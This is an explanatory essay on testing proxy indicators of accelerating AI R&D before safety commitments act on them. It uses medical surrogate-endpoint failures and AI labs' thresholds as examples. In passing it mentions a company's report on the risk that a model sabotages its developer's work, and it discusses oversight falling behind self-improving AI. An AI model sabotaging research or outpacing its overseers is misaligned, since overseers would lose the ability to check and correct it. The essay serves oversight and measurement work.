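# Validating proxy indicators of accelerating AI progress before acting on them

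## Why a rising indicator can mislead

A proxy indicator is something people measure because they cannot easily measure what they care about. Doctors use cholesterol as a proxy for the risk of a heart attack. AI companies count the code that their AI systems write, partly as a proxy for how much those systems speed up the development of their successors. Validating an indicator means testing, before anyone acts on it, whether changes in it reliably reflect changes in what it stands for. Medical statisticians have had formal methods for this since 1989, when a trial also showed why they were needed.

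After a heart attack, many patients have premature heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Doctors knew that these beats were associated with sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. It enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable monitor, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. It then randomized only patients in whom a drug could suppress the beats, so by the measure doctors had been watching, the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison.

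Two of the drugs were encainide and flecainide. The investigators assigned 755 patients to one or the other and 743 to a placebo, and stopped both arms early. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 on placebo (3.5 percent) had died, according to the final count in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups.

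Fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor following patients one at a time would have had little warning from these milder problems. The trial's designers had not expected to find harm. The biostatistician David DeMets writes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that the trial had a formal statistical boundary for stopping if the drugs helped, but only an advisory one for stopping if they hurt.

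CAST shows that a plausible mechanism, a known correlation and a drug that visibly moves the indicator are together not enough to validate the indicator. It does not show that indicators generally fail. Its patients were a narrow, high-risk group, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the result to heart conditions that the trial never covered.

### Indicator, outcome, treatment, trigger

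Four terms describe the trial and also apply to AI. An *indicator* is an easily observed quantity that people use in place of the *outcome*, which is what the decision is about. A *treatment* is a change whose effect someone wants to know. A *trigger* is the level of an indicator or outcome at which a commitment takes effect.

| Term | Nearest medical term | In CAST | In AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
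| Indicator | Surrogate endpoint | Premature heartbeats per hour | Code merged (accepted into the shared codebase) per engineer |
| Outcome | True endpoint | Death | The pace of AI capability progress, and how much of it AI causes |
| Treatment | Treatment or intervention | Encainide or flecainide | Giving researchers more capable AI, or having them use it more |
| Trigger | Approval standard | Enough suppression to justify prescribing | The level of progress at which a safety commitment takes effect |

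People use indicators because outcomes tend to be late, rare or expensive to observe. Trials take longer when the event they measure is uncommon, such as a heart attack or HIV infection, and *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that the wait also delays research, since scientists must see results before they can improve a treatment. After an organ transplant, some patients live for years with slow immune rejection, so a trial that waits for the organ to fail is costly and often not feasible, as *Challenges and opportunities for designing clinical trials for antibody mediated rejection* explains. Outcomes are also noisy. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* observes that how a patient feels, functions or survives often depends on many things, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to expose the harm, whereas a monitor can count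 one patient's premature beats in a day.

The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. A developer learns how capable a model is only after training it, and a change in the rate of improvement takes several models to show. Progress also depends on chips, data and hiring, not just on any help AI gives. Counts of merged code, by contrast, are available every day.

### AI that helps to build AI

The outcome matters so much because of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. Automation could range from AI only suggesting hypotheses to teams of AI researchers doing all of the work.

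The process might speed itself up. An AI system finds a software improvement that goes into a more capable system, which then finds the next improvement sooner. A company could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computing power allowed, around the clock. The computer scientist I. J. Good described the extreme version in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion." In the vocabulary above, the outcome of one round becomes the treatment in the next, which does not happen with drugs because a heart drug cannot invent a better one.

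The loop could also weaken. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and academia. Some participants expected compounding acceleration. Others thought that each round of automation might yield too little to drive the next, or that computing power and the tasks AI could not do would limit overall progress. Another possibility was that progress would be fast but would keep creating new kinds of work for people. Both main camps had ready explanations for contrary evidence, which should worry anyone who designs an indicator. For example, if AI took over more tasks, one camp would interpret this as momentum, while the other would interpret it as a sign that the easy tasks were running out.

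AI companies have since handed over much more of the work, and they publish figures on how much. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That average covers widely varying results, from 79 percent success on checks of training runs to failure on about three quarters of the harder coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

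These are indicators in the sense defined above, and the companies track many more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has sections on agent usage, researchers' time, lines of code changed, experiments and a capabilities index (one score fitted to many benchmarks). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public follow how much of the R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Only the capabilities index comes close to measuring progress itself, while the rest describe research inputs or activity.

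OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September under the same title, reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. It cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with those figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The company also wrote that the figures fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. So there is little doubt at OpenAI that research is accelerating, but the size of the effect is uncertain, which matters for any commitment that takes effect at a stated level of acceleration.

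### Four ways a stand-in fails

In 1996 DeMets and Thomas Fleming, another biostatistician, sorted the failures of surrogate endpoints into four kinds. Fleming later went through them with cases in a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

**An indicator can be correlated with an outcome without affecting it.** Pregnant women with HIV who have high counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies. A drug called interleukin-2 raises the count, but Fleming said that giving it late in pregnancy does not affect transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus passes from mother to child. In AI, a benchmark score can similarly rise without the model becoming more capable when test questions leak into its training data. Chan and colleagues note this risk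 for tests drawn from public sources.

Fleming's motto for this is "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A correlate can still be useful for detection. Doctors can use prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, to help detect cancer whether or not the protein helps cause it. But changing the level of a marker may not change the disease. Likewise, the amount of merged code could be a fair sign of which company is ahead but a poor guide to what happens when that company gives its engineers a better coding agent.

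**The indicator captures only one of several paths to the outcome.** Certain antibiotic-resistant bacteria live in the gut and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers became interested in a quicker test of whether the drug clears the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live elsewhere, such as on the skin, where a gut sample misses them. Coding agents could similarly speed up one part of AI research without affecting the others. In one scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, AI automates writing code and running experiments but not inventing research programs or operating data centers. The amount of merged code would then rise sharply while progress rose only a little.

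**A treatment can work without changing the indicator.** Children with chronic granulomatous disease have weakened immune systems and suffer serious infections. Researchers hoped that gamma-interferon would help by making the children's cells better at killing bacteria. They planned to measure bacterial killing, partly to avoid giving half the children three placebo injections a week, but worried that this measure might mislead them and ran a trial with a clinical endpoint. The drug reduced that endpoint by 70 percent but had no effect on measured bacterial killing. If the researchers had relied on the indicator, they would have rejected an effective treatment. Similarly, an AI system that picked better experiments could speed up progress without engineers merging more code. This is plausible, since Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas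 would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

**The treatment also acts on the outcome in other ways.** Fleming classed CAST as an example of this. His classification is an interpretation, because the investigators never found out how the drugs killed, but the extra deaths must have come by some route that the heartbeat count did not capture. Similarly, a coding agent could increase the amount of merged code while introducing errors that reviewers miss and that later spoil experiments. Chan and colleagues list the rate at which such errors escape review among the quantities that are still poorly known.

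Another of Fleming's cases is Epogen, a drug for patients with end-stage kidney disease, who have too few red blood cells. It raises their hematocrit, the share of the blood that red cells make up. Among patients in a trial of two doses, each additional ten points of hematocrit was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose did, so deaths would have been expected to fall by at least a quarter. Instead, they rose by 30 percent, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

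The fluoride trial also gives reason to be wary of counting lines of code to measure progress. Women lose bone after menopause and break bones more easily, and sodium fluoride stimulates the body to make more bone. In the trial of 202 women that DeMets describes, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35 percent, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the comparison group.

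A coding agent can write code faster, help to choose experiments and introduce bugs, all at the same time. Fleming pointed out that a drug trial shows only the drug's net effect. An indicator can therefore match the outcome for a while because a hidden benefit happens to cancel a hidden harm, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel in the next model.

### When a high reading calls for restraint

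The medical methods need one adjustment before they fit AI. In medicine, a good result on an indicator usually permits an action. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can grant a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, and it grants full approval only after the drug improves the outcome that endpoint stands in for. In AI, a high reading usually calls for restraint, or at least for more safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a case from version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Once Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated R&D, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap.

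Medical statisticians have worried most about surrogate endpoints that make a drug look better than it is, because patients may then take something that kills them. With an AI indicator, the most dangerous failure is missing a real acceleration. An indicator that exaggerates acceleration brings on precautions too early, which also does harm. But progress may speed up by a route the indicator misses, just as gamma-interferon worked by a route that the measure of bacterial killing missed. In that case, no commitment takes effect and the company carries on as before.

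The default is also different. A regulator who doubts a surrogate endpoint can keep the drug off the market until better evidence arrives, but if a company ignores an indicator of AI progress because it doubts it, development continues. Requiring medicine's standard of proof for every alarm would in practice mean having no alarm. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

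## Stating the outcome and the decision first

People watching AI companies have to define "dramatic acceleration", whereas the arrhythmia trial's outcome, death, needed no definition. Their choice of definition can determine whether they find it. Someone who picks the measure, the comparison years and the response after seeing the figures can reach almost any conclusion, possibly without meaning to cheat.

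In drug trials, investigators guard against this by writing the question down in advance. Under an international guideline, ICH E9(R1), they should specify the patients, the treatment and its alternative, the variable they will measure, how they will summarize it, and how they will handle events that interfere, such as a patient stopping the drug. A test for accelerating AI progress needs a similar statement that names the outcome, the treatment whose contribution is in question and the comparison period. Because a high reading in AI is a reason for restraint, the statement should also name the action that follows.

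### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one of the more detailed attempts to state the outcome first. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, sets a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D, because it considers this field easier to assess and because acceleration there could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

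The company can reach the threshold in either of two ways. One is substitution, which means its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. This condition depends on what the models could do, regardless of progress so far, so checking it requires no comparison period. It does require a test, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

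The other route is "dramatic acceleration," which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to R&D. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate it has observed without those contributions over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

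The standard of proof is low, which is appropriate for an alarm. The first part requires only a forecast and the second only plausibility, so Anthropic would not have to wait for a causal estimate before acting. The three-generation rule applies to the baseline and prevents one unusually good old model from raising the threshold, but the policy sets no minimum length for the new, faster period.

### What a doubled rate amounts to

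Anthropic explains the doubling in a footnote, using an example in which the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, then grows ninefold. A doubled rate means two normal years of progress in one, and because the growth compounds, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year.

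AI researchers can improve algorithms more easily than they can build chip factories and power stations. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81, which is a factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic research would have to do three normal years' work in one. On a logarithmic scale, let *c* be the normal yearly growth of compute, *a* the normal yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, and *a′* the growth that a doubled rate requires. Then

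*c* + *a′* = 2(*c* + *a*), and therefore *a′*/*a* = 2 + *c*/*a*.

The ratio is 3 when compute and algorithms normally contribute equally. It rises to 4 if compute normally contributes twice as much as algorithms, because algorithms then start from a smaller share of overall progress.

Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore fall well short. Suppose AI doubled every researcher's effective output and all of the extra effort turned into better algorithms, which then improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. With compute still tripling, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year instead of ninefold, which is only one and a half times the normal rate on a log scale. If researchers spent part of the extra time waiting for chips, the gain would be smaller still. Anthropic says in the same footnote that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

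The definition needs an attribution clause because progress can double without any help from AI. If a company opened enough data centers to raise its compute 27-fold in a year, and algorithms tripled as usual, effective compute would also grow 81-fold.

### Two clarifications

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February, and both revisions concerned how the outcome was defined. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at 2018–2024 rates, into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in capabilities, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The two readings differ considerably, according to the arithmetic above.

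The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the growth of effective compute from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI-assisted research keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without AI assistance, since 9 is 3 squared, but progress is no faster than in previous years. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the gains from AI, leaving progress on trend. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this has been hard to define operationally.

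That is a reasonable choice for a warning about runaway progress, but a company could owe half of its progress to AI without reaching the threshold, and the pace could jump when the shortage ended. Anyone who adopts the definition should record both comparisons separately, even if only the combination triggers action.

### Choosing the baseline before the result

How much progress appears to have accelerated depends on the comparison period. Suppose a company's last five models, released at equal intervals, raised its capabilities index at rates of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 12 points a year, and the newest model raises it at 25. That is more than double the five-model average of 11.2, but slightly less than double the 12.7 average of the fastest three-model stretch. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the rate of progress had doubled.

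Suppose that AI had contributed significantly to the last two of the old models. Removing them from the baseline without AI leaves 8, 10 and 12, with an average of 10. The new rate is then well over double the baseline on either method. AI assistance has grown gradually, so there is no obvious date at which to end the baseline. The company has to choose one and keep to it. If it lets the baseline roll forward, each period of AI-assisted progress will raise the baseline used to judge the next.

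The statement should also cover interruptions, as a trial protocol does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company planned to deploy. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. A pause makes progress look slower in calendar time, even though the AI is no less useful to researchers. A forecast of how soon the world will face more capable models should therefore include the paused weeks, while an estimate of how much AI speeds up research should exclude them.

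### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define it

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI R&D, indicated by either of two signs. The leading sign is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging sign is that the model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, five times as fast as in 2024 (in four weeks, for example) and can sustain that pace for several months.

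In Anthropic's illustrative numbers, a fivefold rate of progress would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to advance at nine times their normal logarithmic rate. The conversion is rough because OpenAI counts model generations rather than effective compute, but it suggests that Anthropic could reach its threshold of a doubled rate long before an equally automated OpenAI reached Critical by the lagging sign.

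Requiring several months of fast progress protects OpenAI against a fluke, but it delays action when progress is fastest. If progress is five times as fast as in 2024, a four-month wait would let through 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The leading sign, a superhuman research scientist, could in principle give earlier notice, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not saying what separates such a scientist from AI that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators.

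The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are looser. These "critical capability levels" are each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to open a foreseeable path to severe harm. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had two such levels for machine-learning R&D. A model reached the acceleration level if its use in AI development had made progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The acceleration level didn't specify how much faster was "substantially" or which period set the historical rates.

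Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, adds lower "tracked" levels in certain domains, according to an update to Google DeepMind's earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind lists a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, but only critical levels for machine-learning R&D. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) likewise places the new tiers in misalignment and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

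| | Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical (lagging sign) | Google DeepMind, acceleration (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Doubled progress in aggregate capabilities | Help worth one mid-career engineer per researcher | A model generation in one-fifth of the time | Substantially faster AI progress |
| Baseline | Expected rate, and fastest past rate over three or more generations, both without significant AI help | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
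| Duration of the new rate | No minimum; a forecast is enough | Not applicable | Several months | No minimum |
| Attribution | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The model's own impact; no test given | The model causes the improvement; no test given | Progress results from using AI |
| Consequence | Safety work, reporting and, in some cases, delay | High-standard security controls | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards | Security and deployment mitigations |

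### What the companies have promised to do

A threshold matters only if crossing it leads to action, and the three frameworks, all written by the companies themselves, vary in how firmly they promise it. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, assess alignment systematically and get outside review of its risk reports. Its recommendations for the industry go much further. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

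Some of the planned work consists of public goals, which Anthropic distinguishes from hard commitments. Its firmer promises concern review and delay. Once a model crosses the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers it and has significant redactions. If Anthropic has not yet made its models safe enough, it also promises to delay development and deployment when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong safety argument. It promises no delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which seems at least as likely, though it would "strongly consider" a pause.

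OpenAI makes a more strongly worded commitment to halt further development at the Critical threshold, but only until it has itself specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Its leadership can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisory group. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

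The framework has the same halt clause for cybersecurity, and events there offer some evidence of how it works in practice. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It kept many research workloads paused until they met new security requirements, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluation. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and is the first externally deployed model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The "halt" was therefore a partial, temporary pause during which OpenAI improved its safeguards. That may have been sensible, but a reader of the framework would hardly have predicted it. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

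Google DeepMind's security levels have been recommendations from early on. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the second version of its framework, it described them as the minimum that frontier developers in general should apply, and it recommended particularly high levels for machine-learning R&D. Version 3.0 extended the framework's deployment procedures to large internal deployments, which matter here because a model can speed up research without being released to the public. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

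A statement that left less to later judgment might look like this one, from an invented company writing in January:

- **Outcome:** the yearly gain on a capabilities index, calculated for each major model under rules that the company has already published.
- **Treatment:** the use of AI agents in research and engineering, compared with the tools that staff had at the end of 2023.
- **Comparison:** the fastest stretch of three models finished before 2024, and a forecast of what current staff and compute would achieve with the 2023 tools. The company files the forecast before it tests the new model.
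- **Action:** if the new rate is at least double both, and an outside reviewer finds automation a plausible major cause, the company postpones its next large training run until the reviewer accepts its safety argument. It announces the decision within 14 days. If the evidence is unclear, the reviewer decides by the same deadline.

The company could no longer change the baseline after a surprising result, and everyone would know in advance who makes the decision. People could still disagree about the forecast, and the reviewer could still be wrong.

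### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have mostly chosen a measure that is easier to count, the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The developers choose the capability thresholds in that framework themselves.

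In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets these legal requirements. This document depends on the compute thresholds set in law, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not.

Compute is useful as a legal trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of what a model can do. But it is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At the 27-fold rate calculated above, the same drop would take about eight months. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes outdated fastest when AI is speeding up algorithmic research. The leading companies will probably remain covered,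 since their largest models use more compute each year, but smaller developers could reach the same capabilities while staying below the threshold.

Passing such a threshold also does not show whether progress is speeding up, or why. Toner and colleagues found that the new transparency laws do not focus on indicators of automated AI R&D. A company could comply fully with these laws while regulators learned little about how much of its research was automated.

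OpenAI has suggested a measure closer to capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared limits. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could be used to judge when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI has not proposed exact levels, so the plan does not yet contain a trigger.

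### Is pace the right place to stop?

One could object that the pace of progress is itself only a stand-in. Nobody is hurt by a rising capabilities index. What people fear is harm, and pace is one step on the way to it:

| Step | Example | Threshold that uses it | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, staff, spending on AI agents | EU AI Act, SB 53 | The resources may go to something other than research |
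| Activity | Code merged, experiments run | None of those above | The code may be faulty or the experiments uninformative |
| Output | Research tasks finished, better algorithms found | OpenAI's High level, roughly | Other bottlenecks may hold back overall progress |
| Pace | Capability gained per year | Anthropic's dramatic acceleration, OpenAI's Critical level | Oversight may improve just as quickly |
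| Harm | Deaths, economic damage, loss of human control | None; it would be too late | |

The objection is correct, but there are good reasons to test indicators against the pace of progress rather than the harm it might cause. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No one can test an indicator against a series of such events, and no one should wait for one. Precautions that worked would also prevent the harm the indicator predicted, so a useful alarm would look like a false one. Pace also bears on many dangers at once. Anthropic is concerned that rapid progress would bring several threats close together, and OpenAI is concerned that new risks would emerge faster than its oversight practices could identify and reduce them.

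Measuring only acceleration leaves out security and how well a company understands its models, and two companies progressing equally fast could differ greatly in both. A model could also become dangerous without any acceleration, so a threshold for acceleration cannot replace thresholds for particular dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both keep separate thresholds for biological weapons.

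The written statement should therefore list the link from pace to harm as an assumption, part of which can be checked. If the fear is that oversight will fall behind, a company can compare the time it takes to assess a model with the time it takes to build the next one. Anthropic publishes its main risk reports every three to six months. If each model generation took four weeks, which is OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement, at least three new generations would arrive between reports. Anthropic also promises an additional analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public. With four-week generations, the next model could arrive before that analysis.

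## Measuring the pace of progress itself

The pace of AI progress cannot be counted the way deaths were in the heart trial, so anyone checking an indicator against it must first build a way to measure it. Errors in that measurement limit what the check can show. The two main measures researchers use are an index that combines benchmark scores and a record of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In 2026 the two gave different estimates of how much progress had sped up.

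### From many benchmarks to one scale

A single benchmark measures progress for only a few years. Early models fail almost every question and later ones pass almost all of them, and in both cases the score cannot show which of two models is better. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models can be compared over a longer period. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

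Such indexes use item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In a common form of it, the expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*C*ᵢ − *D*ⱼ))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50 percent when *C* equals *D*. A program searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the recorded scores. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they were never run on the same benchmark, provided that models in between link them through shared benchmarks.

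The scores do not determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 160 is not "twice as capable" as one at 80. But if progress goes from 10 points a year to 20, the pace has doubled whatever the size of a point, so estimates of acceleration are usually ratios of two slopes.

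That ratio still depends on the shape of the scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes in half of its attempts. On the usual logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the first step much easier, because tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. If a company's models improved at a constant rate, they would pass through that range quickly, and the chart would show an acceleration even though the rate of improvement hadn't changed.

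Errors that affect all tasks alike distort the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. It did not test for the bias that would arise if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The human times would then be too short for those tasks only, which could change the doubling time.

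The choice of benchmarks matters most at the top of the scale. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 140 and steepness 0.1. A model at 130 scores 27 percent and one at 150 scores 73 percent, so the benchmark separates them easily. A model at 170 scores 95 percent and one at 180 scores 98 percent, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. The measured pace of the newest models therefore depends on whichever benchmarks are still hard for them, and these are mostly tasks with clear answers that a computer can grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

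### Estimating a change of slope

To test for acceleration, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

*y*(*t*) = α + β*t* + γ · max(0, *t* − τ).

Progress runs at β points a year before the date τ and at β + γ afterward, so the speedup is (β + γ)/β. The model assumes that there is no sudden jump at τ. Suppose a hypothetical company gains a steady 10 points a year, plus a one-time gain of 6 points from a single release. A line drawn from just before that release to a year after it rises 16 points, which looks like a speedup of 1.6. Measured over two years, the apparent rate falls to 13 points a year, and it keeps falling over longer periods, but someone who has to decide in the first year cannot wait for that data.

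One defense is to fit several kinds of curve, hold out some models, and see which curve best predicts them. Epoch AI did this with four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used one line for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and another for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI puts the best models' progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. AI agents were doing little AI research at that time, so a new training method alone can more than double the pace of progress.

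Epoch AI's published scores also show how much an estimate of acceleration can depend on a few models. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, a rise of 12.9 points a year. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, scores rose 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the comparison ends instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out in July with a slightly lower score, the rise is only 1.4 times as fast. Uncertainty about Fable 5's score alone (its 90 percent interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8) could put the 1.7 figure anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1.

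### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can normally study only public models. Anthropic gave METR internal access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

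*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on both stages of training, the computing power spent in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

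METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which by METR's estimate has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, rose to about 1.9 once METR could include recent unreleased models.

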